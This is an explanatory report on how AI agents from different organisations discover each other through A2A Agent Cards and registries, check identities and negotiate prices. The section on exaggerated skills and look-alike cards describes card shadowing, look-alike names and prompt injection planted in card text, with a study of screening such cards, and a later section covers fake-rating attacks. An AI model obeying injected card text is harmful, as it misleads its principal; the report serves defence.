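# How AI Agents of Different Organisations Negotiate and Carry Out Tasks, and Why Human Oversight Drops Out

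## Agents, the organisations they act for, and how much they deal with each other today

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a purchasing system. It plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats until the task is done. Organisations mostly use agents for internal work like writing code and sorting documents, but an agent that can send messages and place orders can also deal with someone else's agent. It can look for a supplier, agree a price with the supplier's agent and follow the order through to delivery over days or weeks, without needing a person on either side to do anything after the first instruction. This is technically possible but still uncommon in late 2026.

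### Agents and principals

An agent differs from other software that uses a language model because it runs in a loop of planning, acting and observing. A program that sends each incoming invoice to a model and files the answer has no loop, because it doesn't respond to what happens next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, excludes such programs for that reason. It divides an agent into the model, which plans; the harness, a program that runs the loop by turning the model's text into actions and feeding the outcomes back in; and the scaffold, which supplies tools and memory. The division matters for supervision because the harness can include an approval point, a step at which the agent must stop until a person agrees. A developer has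 to add this step and can also remove it.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The term comes from law and economics. When an estate agent sells a house, for example, the owner is the principal. Reid and colleagues add that the principal is ultimately responsible for what the agent does. The counterparty is the other organisation in a dealing, or the agent that acts for it.

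A persistent agent keeps its memory, credentials and contacts across tasks and continues running between instructions, while some other agents last only for a single task. If a persistent agent bought hardware in March, in September it still has a record of the supplier's discount and a login to the purchasing system, and it may follow an instruction its principal has forgotten and reorder when stock runs low. Reid and colleagues list persistence as a separate risk factor because such agents can accumulate resources and information beyond what their owner decided on at the start.

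### What changes at an organisational boundary

An organisational boundary is the line past which an organisation cannot inspect, configure or stop the agents it deals with. Suppose a company asks its purchasing agent to buy forty servers, and a hardware supplier has a sales agent. The purchase takes six steps.

1. **Find.** The buyer's agent searches for suppliers whose agents sell servers and reads what each one offers (under the A2A standard described below, in a file called an Agent Card).
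2. **Negotiate.** The agents exchange offers on price, delivery date and warranty. Each works from a reservation price, the worst price its principal will accept, which it usually keeps secret.
3. **Prove authority.** The supplier's agent needs evidence that the buyer's agent acts for the company it names and may spend the sum in question. A record of that permission, with its limits and expiry, is a mandate.
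4. **Carry out.** The supplier's agent reserves the stock and arranges shipping, perhaps by delegation, which means passing that part of the job, and some of the authority to do it, to a carrier's agent.
5. **Pay.** The buyer's agent releases the money, at once or on delivery.
6. **Record.** Each side stores what the agents agreed and did, in case the servers arrive late or turn out to be the wrong model.

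If both agents belonged to one company, an engineer could read both logs, correct both sets of instructions and switch either agent off. When the agents belong to different companies, each company sees only its own side. The buyer does not know whether the supplier wants to clear old stock this month, and the supplier does not know how badly the buyer needs the machines. Reid and colleagues call this cross-organisational opacity. Neither company can inspect the design or current state of the other's agent, and their logs, identity systems and monitoring stay separate unless somebody connects them.

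The two principals also want different things. Both want the sale to go through, but every dollar off the price is a gain for the buyer and a loss for the supplier. This changes what counts as a fault. A supplier's agent is doing its job when it conceals its lowest price from the buyer's agent, but if an agent conceals its remaining budget from a colleague's agent in the same company, something has probably gone wrong.

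Mistakes are also harder to undo. If the buyer's agent orders 400 servers instead of 40, the company can shut the agent down in seconds, but it cannot withdraw the order alone, because the order is a commitment, an act that binds the principal to a counterparty. To cancel it, the company needs the supplier's goodwill, a cancellation clause or a court. Reid and colleagues point out that all of these work at human or legal speed.

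### Three settings for agents that interact

How much an organisation can do about these problems depends on the rules it shares with the counterparty. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two agents in an interaction share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. In the server example, a company's IT agent would ask the company's own purchasing agent for machines. The company trusts both because it knows where they came from, and it can impose any control it likes on the whole system.

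Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules. They may negotiate these themselves, as a buyer and a supplier do in a standing supply contract, or accept a marketplace operator's terms. The rules have a contractual layer, which covers obligations, liability and disputes, and a technical layer, which covers common message formats, identity checks and monitoring. Reid and colleagues compare the arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both countries follow one international framework. Each company still controls only its own agent, but it has somewhere to take a complaint.

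In open environments there is no common authority. A buyer's agent can come across a supplier that nobody vouches for, and it may not be able to tell which company the other party acts for, or whether that party is an agent at all. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any such counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it looks at first. An organisation can restrict its agents to a few actions that cannot do much harm, or give them more freedom and have them rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. The infrastructure for those standards is still largely immature.

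Whatever its technology can do, an organisation determines which setting its agents work in by how it deploys them. A purchasing agent that has dealt only with contracted suppliers enters an open environment once its owner lets it answer strangers. A company can also enter an open environment without much thought by putting a customer-service agent on a public website, where anyone can send it queries, including other people's agents.

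### The Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents built by different parties describe themselves, hand over tasks and return results. Before A2A, developers had to write custom code for every pair of agents. According to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and that June handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed on 12 March 2026. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs and which also houses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that connects an agent to tools and data. The project's announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026), presents the move as protection against control by any single vendor. Rijo explains that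 an agent handing over a task sees only what the other agent chooses to return, and none of its reasoning, memory or tools.

### How common such dealings are

A2A's backers most often quote an adoption figure from the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), which reports that more than 150 organisations supported the standard by April 2026, up from just over 50 a year earlier. The supporters it names include Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and SAP, which sell the software other companies build agents with. Their support means that customers could use A2A, but it does not show how many do or how many have bought anything through it. The August announcement repeated the figure of over 150 and said that A2A runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but gave no volumes.

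A picture caption in Rijo's November 2026 explainer gives a much lower figure for use, 5 of 22 AI firms. The caption does not name the 22 firms or define use, so the figure cannot serve as an adoption rate. It also does not contradict the larger number, which counts a growing list of supporters, not use within a fixed group of firms.

Counting Agent Cards on the public web gives a closer measure of actual deployment. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a catalogue by the directory APIs.io, lists 421 providers in its network that publish a card at the standard address, of which 258 conform to version 1.0.0 of the specification. The count could understate how much the standard is used, because companies can also share cards privately with known partners. It could also overstate it, because a published card shows only that an agent is open to contact, and perhaps nobody has ever contacted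 it.

Even heavy A2A traffic could stay within one organisation, because the standard connects agents from different vendors and one company may use several. When a firm's Salesforce agent passes a job to the same firm's SAP agent, A2A is in production, but one organisation governs both agents. Google's *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents* marks the protocol's first anniversary with an example in which the two sides do not bargain and their interests do not conflict. A researcher's agent sends a protein sequence to a specialist agent called FoldRun, which picks a suitable structure-prediction program, runs it and returns the result.

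Practitioners' accounts fit this reading. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, and found that multi-agent coordination by design within a single organisation was "rare". Companies had several agents but had not connected them, apart from coding tools that start helper agents to work on parts of a problem. The consultation was small (the study thanks ten people for it) and covers one moment in a fast-moving market. Still, a company that has not yet connected its own agents is unlikely to have connected them to a supplier's. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, Mohamed Khalfallah of the consultancy Emerton Data likewise said that users are still building agents for single tasks, and that his firm relies heavily on MCP but not yet much on A2A.

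Larger surveys give somewhat higher numbers. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that Deloitte surveyed 501 senior US business leaders between April and June 2026. Of these, 15% said they had multi-agent deployments that were both orchestrated and at scale, while 42% were testing small numbers of agents. Tata Consultancy Services asked a narrower question of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries. Sostav's summary of that survey, *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, reports that 9% had agents that could safely coordinate work across different company applications, and 10% let agents take decisions in several business functions without a person's agreement. Executives may overstate their own companies' progress, which could partly explain why these figures are higher than "rare"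 suggests. Neither the 15% nor the 9% measures how many companies have agents that deal with another company's agent, because an orchestrated deployment can be entirely internal and the Tata question is about a company's own applications.

### Who is on the other side

Some agents negotiate across organisational boundaries every day, mostly with people. Pactum's agents bargain on Walmart's behalf with people at its suppliers, within limits that Walmart sets. HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with freight carriers by phone and email for operators that include DHL, Ryder and Flexport. Reid and colleagues report that the carriers' side is also largely human for now, and they regard negotiation between two agents as a near-term extension of these systems. They may well be right, but that change would remove a person, such as a supplier's sales manager, who can query an absurd offer before anyone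 signs. A good record against human counterparties is therefore only partial evidence of how the same agent would do against another agent.

Software already handles both sides of some deals. Advertisers' and publishers' systems bid against each other in auctions that clear in milliseconds, and Tesla's Autobidder trades the output of a large battery in South Australia. But each of these programs is built for one kind of market. They exchange bids in a fixed format and cannot negotiate other terms, such as a warranty. Reid and colleagues note that agents built on language models have not yet entered the advertising auctions.

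Since mid-2026, companies in advertising have nonetheless come closest to putting such agents on both sides of a deal. Digiday's *58% of ad execs expect agentic buying to hit scale* reports that the agency groups WPP and Omnicom are each testing a buyer agent, while CNN and News UK are building seller agents to handle the requests. One practical motive is to save integration work. Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising technology firm Adform, estimates that a custom integration for deals with a platform that sells publishers' ad space takes 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard. Two such standards for agents, AAMP and AdCP, are competing. *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Schlosser said in September 2026 that neither was running at scale.

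A survey by the trade body IAB Europe shows that expectations for agentic buying are well ahead of current use. Of 50 advertising executives, 58% expected it to reach operational use or scale within a year. Of the 47 who answered a question about autonomy, 36 had either no agentic system in daily use or one that people direct or plan alongside. Digiday's *AI is changing programmatic buying faster than who controls it* adds that 38% of the 29 respondents asked about specific workflows, about eleven companies, selected agentic buying and selling, though a company could give that answer with an agent on only one side of the deal. Rijo (2026), in *IAB Europe finds 86% use AI for marketing*, points out that with 29 respondents, a single answer moves the result by more than three points. The survey was also designed and run by the industry's own association.

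Consumer shopping through agents is at an earlier stage and varies between countries. In July 2026 France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, described agentic commerce as not yet available there. Since January 2026, Mastercard has let some cardholders in Australia authorise an agent to complete purchases, but an agent that pays at an ordinary online shop is not dealing with another agent. Few shops have prepared for agents. PPC Land reports that Originality.ai scanned more than 3 million websites in May 2026 and found 26 that had implemented the commerce protocol Google launched in January.

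Agents have also begun to deal with each other without anyone arranging it. General-purpose assistants such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, can contact a company's customer service for their users, where another agent may answer. Reid and colleagues say that a growing share of requests to such services comes from agents or AI browsers, but they give no figure. These may already be the most frequent dealings between agents of different principals. They involve small matters such as refunds and account changes, and take place in an open environment.

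Planned trade between companies' agents will probably start in a more orderly setting. The Mitsubishi Research Institute, a Japanese think tank, wrote in October 2026 that companies still use agents mainly internally. According to Mynavi News, it sees manufacturing supply chains as a promising first use for trade between companies' agents, because the firms there already have trading relationships and the digital systems to support them. A company that orders servers from a supplier it has used for years is in a similar position.

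## How an agent finds another organisation's agent

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* fixes the format of an Agent Card but leaves open how an agent finds one, and lists three ways to do it. An agent can fetch the card from a standard address on a company's website, search a registry (a directory of agents), or use a card that an engineer has put in its settings. The last method is enough for a company that buys only from suppliers it knows. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft internet standard, also covers agents that search in the middle of a task. An agent that searches this way picks the counterparty itself, and nobody at the buyer's company has to see the shortlist.

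### From a web address to a connection

Suppose the agent that needs forty servers knows the domain name of a supplier, an invented company called Harlow Servers. It adds the standard path `/.well-known/agent-card.json` to the domain and requests the file. If Harlow has a public agent, Harlow's web server returns that agent's card. *Agent Discovery in A2A*, the project's own guide, recommends this method for public agents, but the buyer's agent must already know the supplier's domain. To find companies that sell servers, it needs a registry it can search by skill, or an ordinary web search.

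A shortened card for Harlow's sales agent might look like this:

| Field | Harlow's entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Harlow Sales Agent | A readable label, which another agent could also use |
| `description` | Sells rack servers to businesses in Europe | Free text on the agent's purpose |
| `provider` | Harlow Servers Ltd and its website | The organisation behind the agent (optional) |
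| `version` | 2.1.0 | The current release of the agent |
| `supportedInterfaces` | JSON-RPC at agents.harlow.example, then HTTP+JSON at the same address | Where and how to connect, in order of preference |
| `capabilities` | Push notifications: yes. Streaming: no | Technical features. With push notifications, Harlow's agent can report progress on a long order unprompted |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | Plain text, JSON | The formats the agent accepts and returns |
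| `skills` | Server quotes: price and delivery date for 1 to 500 rack servers. Tags: hardware, servers | The jobs on offer, with keywords and sample requests |
| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | OAuth 2.0 | How a caller has to log in (optional) |
| `signatures` | One signature and the ID of its key | Evidence of where the card came from (optional) |

Only eight of the fourteen fields in version 1.0 of the card are compulsory (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, *We Have All the Cards*, 2026). A valid card can therefore leave out the company behind the agent and the signature. The card has no field for prices or stock, so the agents have to settle those in messages.

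The buyer's agent then decides whether the skills fit. Their descriptions are free text, which goes straight into the language model's input. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), compares the sample requests in a card to product copy. Suppliers have no shared vocabulary, so one may offer "rack servers" and another "data-centre hardware". The guide notes that a developer has to let a model judge the match or write separate rules for it.

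If the skills fit, the agent goes down the list of connection methods and takes the first one it supports. The methods offer the same functions, so this choice does not affect what the buyer can ask for. If the agent supports none of them, it cannot connect.

The last step is to log in. Anyone can usually read the card, but the address it points to is normally open only to callers with credentials. The card gives the type of login, but the buyer has to get the credentials separately. A company that has never bought from Harlow may need to open an account first, and at many suppliers that probably still involves a person. Once the agent has logged in, Harlow can send it a fuller card with details it does not publish. The login identifies the calling account, but it does not show that the caller is authorised to spend its principal's money.

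### What a signature can establish

Before placing an order, the buyer needs to know that nobody has altered the card, that Harlow published it, and that Harlow's agent can do the jobs listed. A digital signature can help show that the card is unaltered and, under one condition, that Harlow published it, but it can't help show that the agent can do the jobs.

To sign the card, Harlow's software leaves out the signature field, writes the other fields in a standard order and spacing, and computes a signature from the result with a private key that only Harlow holds. The buyer's agent puts the card it received into the same standard form and checks the signature using Harlow's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one letter of the connection address.

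The weak point is the source of the public key. The specification lets a card include the web address of the key used to check its signature. An impostor can copy Harlow's card, replace the connection address, sign the copy with a new key and link to that key on its own server. The signature will pass the check because nobody has altered the card since the impostor signed it. To catch the fake, the buyer's agent needs to know from another source which key is Harlow's. The buyer's company might have stored the key when it agreed a supply contract, or it might rely on a registry that confirms the key is Harlow's.

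A signature identifies Harlow only to a buyer that already trusts Harlow's key. To anyone else, it shows only that the holder of some key signed the card. This explains why two accounts of signing seem to disagree. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues write that signatures establish who published a card, while Ghumare writes that signing does not establish identity.

An unsigned card also carries some evidence of its origin if the buyer fetches it from Harlow's own domain over an encrypted connection, since only someone in control of the domain could have put it there. A signature is more useful when the card arrives through a registry, or when an intruder has taken over Harlow's website but not its private key. The specification makes signing optional and recommends, but does not require, that clients check signatures. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework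 AG2, describes a client that checks every card it takes in if the developer has supplied a verifier.

A signed card does not prove that the supplier can do the work, because the supplier writes its own list of skills. The specification calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". Harlow could validly sign a card that offers 500 servers within two days, even if it had never shipped a server. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists unverifiable capabilities as one of the basic problems of open agent networks. The buyer needs evidence from outside the card, such as a trial order, a registry that tests its members or the experience of earlier customers.

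### Who can list an agent and who can remove it

How much a listing is worth as evidence depends partly on who controls it.

| Method | Who can add an agent | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's own settings | The buyer's staff | The buyer's staff |
| Fixed web address | Anyone with a domain | Whoever controls the domain |
| Central registry | Anyone the operator admits | The operator |
| Federated registry | Approved registrars, under shared rules | The bodies that the shared rules name |
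| Open blockchain registry | Anyone who pays the transaction fee | No operator, though the owner can change the details |
| Peer-to-peer announcement | Anyone who joins the network | Nobody, though other agents can ignore it |

**Central registries.** The operator of a central registry can check applicants and expel dishonest ones, but it doesn't have to check much. AGNTCY's *Hosted Agent Directory*, the documentation for a free directory, describes a sign-up that requires a GitHub account or an email address. An organisation can then publish its own records and choose whether the public sees them. A public record there is much weaker evidence than a listing made after somebody inspected company papers.

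Central registries also divide the market, since an agent listed in one may be missing from another. AGNTCY (2026) criticises proprietary directories for this. A2A has no standard way to query a registry, so developers may have to write separate code for each one. *Agent Directory* (Jimenez, 2026), a draft by an Ericsson engineer, proposes a common way for agents to register and for clients to search for them by capability. It borrows from a directory for small connected devices, in which an entry lapses unless its owner renews it. This would remove abandoned agents, but not fraudulent ones whose owners keep renewing them.

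**Federated registries.** Several organisations can also share the running of a registry. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, describes a system called OpenAgenet, in which registrars check an applicant's evidence and submit it to a root service. The root service decides whether to accept the entry and publishes a signed record. Separate discovery services answer searches, but only in the fields they are approved for, so a service approved for manufacturing agents must not list medical ones. They may show only current entries that the root service has accepted.

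This gives the buyer more to check than a name and a description. But the system is only partly federated. Different companies can run the registrars and discovery services, and a committee can govern which of them take part, but one root service in each network decides which agents get in. Xu leaves links between separate networks for later work, and the system is so far a prototype and a public pilot. MIT's NANDA project has proposed a related design, in which a small shared index points to records that other organisations host.

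**Peer-to-peer announcement** lets an agent find others without a directory. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent broadcast a short digest of its task. Agents that receive the digest judge whether it is relevant to them, and interested ones ask to connect. The buyer's agent would announce that it needs forty servers and wait for suppliers to reply. There is no registry operator to block newcomers or to expel cheats. The buyer also reveals its need to everyone who receives the message, which could weaken its bargaining position. Zhang and colleagues have simulated the design and built a partial prototype, but have not tested a complete network.

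For an order the size of Harlow's, the safest option in the table is probably to have the buyer's staff choose the suppliers and store their keys in advance. The agent then only has to fetch each supplier's current card, but it will never find a cheaper supplier that nobody at the company has heard of.

### Exaggerated skills and look-alike cards

A dishonest supplier can mislead a buyer's agent before the two exchange a message. The simplest way is to list skills that its own agent lacks. Another is to copy a trusted card and change only the connection address. Ghumare reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls this shadowing. An impostor can also replace a letter in Harlow's name with one from another alphabet that looks the same on screen. Or the card can include instructions for the model that reads it. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads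 as information gets it to follow someone else's instructions.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for such tricks in cards that organisations had published. They checked the standard address on 36.1 million registered domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The method may have missed cards on subdomains, but the total is of the same order as the 421 providers in the APIs.io catalogue. Two people independently classified every card. They agreed on 300 and settled the other 10 by discussion, judging 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

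The malicious card advertised an agent called Einstein for analysing cryptocurrencies. Its otherwise ordinary sales text included a line saying that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for tools of its kind. A person would dismiss this as advertising, but a language model may treat it as an instruction, which makes marketing hard to distinguish from an attack. The reviewers judged only the text of each card, so some of the 282 cards they rated benign could still advertise agents that do not do what they offer.

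The same researchers tested whether a second language model, with no tools or memory, could screen cards before the buyer's agent acted on them. They planted each of ten kinds of manipulation in 60 real cards, producing 600 altered versions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 97% of these and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. The small open model Mistral Nemo caught 34%. On the 310 published cards, GPT-5.5 found 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 found all 28 but flagged almost half of the harmless cards.

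A company that screens cards this way has to decide how many honest suppliers it will turn away, or pay someone to check the flagged cards. The experiment also doesn't show how large the danger is, because it tested whether a model could spot a manipulated card, not how often such a card would fool a working purchasing agent.

### False identities and cheap ratings

Ratings from earlier customers could supply the evidence of competence that a card lacks. The best data on how this works in practice come from ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on blockchains (public ledgers that no single party runs). Anyone can register an agent, and other accounts can rate it. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May.

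| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Accounts that rated agents | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of those accounts flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no valid ratings left once flagged accounts are excluded | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
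| Median cost of submitting a fake rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents offered any service. More than half of the agents registered on Ethereum had no registration file, and many of the others were near copies of one another. Among agents with a usable description, the 50 most common texts covered 77%. This repetition need not be fraud, as one platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate accounts. Still, the number of registrations is a very poor guide to how many agents a buyer could hire.

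The ratings are worse. ERC-8004 bars an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but the owner can open another account and rate it from there. A reviewer does not have to put down a deposit or show that it has dealt with the agent. Creating many identities to gain influence is known as a Sybil attack. At these prices, a thousand fake ratings on Ethereum would cost about $55. According to *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for safer payments between agents that draws on the same study, more than 98% of the ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

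The figures for coordinated accounts may include innocent ones. *AgentValve* looked for accounts that had received their first money from the same source, and it describes the groups it found as candidate campaigns. A platform that funds accounts for its users could leave a similar trace. Even if many of the flagged accounts were innocent, a buyer could not tell which ones, because so few ratings have any link to a real transaction.

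An attacker may not even need many accounts. The simplest score is the average of all ratings, and the standard enforces no common scale. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one further rating *v* can move the average to any target *t*:

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

If an agent has four ratings that average 60, an attacker can raise the average to 90 by submitting a single rating of 210 (5 × 90 − 4 × 60). An attacker can lower a competitor's average in the same way. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

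A buyer's software could stop the crudest manipulation by discarding any rating below 0 or above 100, but the remaining ratings would still not be comparable. Reviewers use the same field for scores out of five, scores out of 100, yes-or-no checks and revenue in dollars. Each rating has a tag that is supposed to show what it measures, but on Ethereum the tag "review" covers both a five-point and a 100-point scale, so a 4 could be a high score or a very low one.

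The designers of ERC-8004 expect each buyer to choose which reviewers to count instead of relying on the plain average, and they expect specialist services to grade the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues point out that these services do not exist yet. A buyer could count only reviewers it already knows, but it would then seldom find ratings for unfamiliar suppliers, where it needs them most.

ERC-8004 also includes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a validator that repeats a task and loses a deposit if it cheats. These checks would test competence more directly than ratings do, but the registry was not yet running on any of the three blockchains in May 2026. The checks would also suit digital work better than hardware orders, since a validator cannot repeat a delivery of forty servers.

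## How two agents reach an agreement

Once the buyer's agent has logged in to Harlow's system, the two agents must agree on a price, a delivery date and a warranty. They can follow a fixed sequence of messages, bargain in ordinary language, or submit their limits to neutral code that works out the price. The fixed sequence is the oldest method, and its designers intended it for machines that shared one goal.

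### A fixed sequence of messages

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for computers in a network to share work. The computer that hands out a task is its manager, and the computer that takes it on is the contractor. Any computer can play either role, or both at once, since a contractor may split its task and hand the parts to other computers.

The manager first announces the task, giving a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. In Smith's example, a network of sensors tracks vehicle traffic, and machine 25 needs readings from one area. It invites bids only from machines in that area that have sensors. Machine 42 replies with its position and a list of three sensors, and machine 25 awards it a contract to use two of them. The manager selects bids to get a good spread of sensors, while each sensor machine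 favours the nearest manager and delays its bid until just before the deadline in case a closer one appears.

These bids contain no price, and the protocol has no step for checking whether a bidder has the sensors it lists. It didn't need one, because the same designers built every machine for one purpose. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) explicitly assumes that the machines are "perfectly willing to accommodate one another".

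An agreement can still be poor, as Davis and Smith show with two managers, A and B, who both want contractor X. On a scale from 0 to 1, A rates X at 0.9 and contractor Y at 0.8, while B rates X at 0.8 and Y at only 0.2. If A gets X and B gets Y, the ratings add up to 1.1. If A takes Y and B gets X, they add up to 1.6. Someone who owned both managers would want A to take Y, but A would have no reason to give up X if the managers belonged to competing companies.

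The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002), a Geneva association of companies and universities, turned the Contract Net into a standard for software agents in general. Its version allows bidders to have their own interests. The manager usually looks for the best price but can also look for the earliest finish.

| Step | Contract Net, 1980 | FIPA version, 2002 | In the server purchase |
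|---|---|---|---|
| Invite | Task announcement | Call for proposals | The buyer asks three suppliers for forty servers, with replies due by Friday |
| Answer | A bid, or usually silence | A proposal or a refusal | Harlow proposes $4,900 each, in three weeks |
| Choose | An award to the winner | An acceptance to the winner and a rejection to the others | The buyer accepts Harlow's proposal |
| Finish | A report with the result | A message of completion or failure | Harlow reports that it has delivered |

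In both versions a bid is binding. Under FIPA's rules, Harlow is committed as soon as the buyer accepts its proposal, and the manager automatically rejects any proposal that misses the deadline. Either agent can reply that it did not understand a message. Another version allows several rounds, in which the manager rejects the first proposals and sends some bidders a revised call to seek a better price.

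This produces a clear record of who committed to what and when, but the fixed order of messages doesn't ensure that their contents are true. Harlow can propose delivery in three weeks without having the stock, and if it then fails to deliver, the standard provides for a failure message but no penalty. FIPA also did not specify what happens to work already under way when the manager cancels.

### Bargaining in free text

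Agents built on language models do not need to follow a set sequence of messages, because they can read and answer whatever the other side writes. They can haggle much as two people would by email.

Suppose the buyer's company will pay at most $5,000 per server and Harlow will accept no less than $4,400. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price in between leaves both companies better off than no deal, so $4,400 to $5,000 is the bargaining range. Harlow's agent opens with an offer of $5,400, and the buyer's agent replies with a counteroffer of $4,200. Harlow's agent comes down to $5,000, the buyer's agent goes up to $4,600, and they settle on $4,750.

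At that price the buyer pays $250 less per server than its limit, and Harlow gets $350 more than its floor. Over forty servers, the buyer gains $10,000 and Harlow gains $14,000. Any other price in the range would divide the same $24,000 differently. If Harlow's floor had been $5,100, no price would have been acceptable to both sides, and the right outcome would have been no deal.

Neither agent knows the range of prices both sides would accept, so each has to infer it from the other's offers. When Harlow's agent offers to sell at $5,000, the buyer's agent learns that Harlow's lowest acceptable price is probably no higher than that. Every concession reveals something about an agent's limit, and an agent that concedes too fast or states its limit costs its principal money. Researchers have tested language models for these mistakes in bargaining experiments.

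Free text also makes it hard to tell when the bargaining has ended. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows a message to hold text, a file or any structured data. The format marks whether a message comes from the client or the agent it contacted, but has no type for an offer or an acceptance. Suppose Harlow's agent writes that it "could do $4,750 for forty" and the buyer's agent answers "that works for us". The buyer's agent may record a purchase while Harlow's agent records an estimate that depends on stock. A2A labels each task with a state, such as "completed", but that wouldn't show whether the agents had agreed to a sale, because the task may only have been to supply a quote.

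An acceptance could also go missing. The specification warns developers not to rely on messages to deliver critical information. The agent that runs the task, here Harlow's, decides which messages to keep in the task's history and may not keep those sent before the task began. Final results belong in a separate output called an artifact. The two companies could put the full terms there, but they would have to arrange that themselves.

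A2A's maintainers deliberately left out commercial rules. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, argue that a general task format cannot hold the rules of every trade, and that trying to include them would make the standard harder to build and slower to change. Such rules go into extensions, which an agent declares in its Agent Card. Both agents must support any compulsory extension before they can proceed. In Jones and Blount's example, a restaurant urgently needs an ingredient, and its agent gets quotes from suppliers' agents through A2A. Once the agent has chosen a supplier, the Universal Commerce Protocol structures the checkout, and a payment protocol called AP2 carries proof that the restaurant authorised the purchase. Any haggling in this example still takes place in ordinary messages.

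Some developers have started to fill that gap. MACH Alliance's *When your agent negotiates against someone else's* describes a test system in which A2A carried the messages and A2CN, a separate draft standard labelled "not for production", supplied the message types for making an offer, countering, accepting and walking away. Orium's *Building Agents?* describes a similar system, in which a buyer's agent negotiates a restock order with three suppliers' agents. An internet draft, *AGTP-Commerce* (2026), would add a standard price format and an explicit message for committing to a transaction. With message types like these, an acceptance can refer to one particular offer, and the agents can still argue in plain language before sending one.

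### Code that sets the price

A company that doesn't trust a language model to haggle can leave the price to ordinary software. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) presents a demonstration of this by Babak Hodjat, the IT company's chief AI officer. Language models find sellers and discuss what is on offer, while a program called the Arbiter makes the binding calculation. A purchase goes as follows:

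1. The buyer's side creates a mandate with the product and a private ceiling on the price, which nobody can change afterwards.
2. The buyer's agent asks the Arbiter to open a negotiation.
3. The seller's software sends a sealed bid containing the lowest price the seller will take. Ordinary code fills in the number, so the seller's language model has no say in it.
4. The Arbiter takes the buyer's ceiling or the catalogue price, whichever is lower, as the upper limit. If the seller's floor is above that limit, it returns "no agreement". Otherwise it calculates a price between the two.
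5. The customer approves the offer. Only then does the system put a hold on the money, confirm that the product is available and issue a receipt.

The customer gives approval in the last step, so a person still makes the commitment. A company could automate that step too, and the ceiling would then act as a spending limit.

In Hodjat's example a customer wants a holiday package with a catalogue price of $1,050. The customer's ceiling is $1,000 and the seller's floor is $910. At a price *p*, the customer gains 1,000 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 910. The Arbiter picks the price that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

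*f*(*p*) = (1,000 − *p*)(*p* − 910) = −*p*² + 1,910*p* − 910,000

The product is largest where its slope is zero:

*f*′(*p*) = −2*p* + 1,910 = 0, so *p* = 955

The slope falls as *p* rises, so this is a maximum. Each side gains $45, and the product is 2,025. At $970 the gains would be $30 and $60, and the product would be 1,800. The two gains add up to $90 at any price, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The Arbiter therefore sets the price halfway between the seller's floor and the buyer's ceiling. If the buyer's ceiling had been $900, below the seller's floor, the Arbiter would have reported no agreement.

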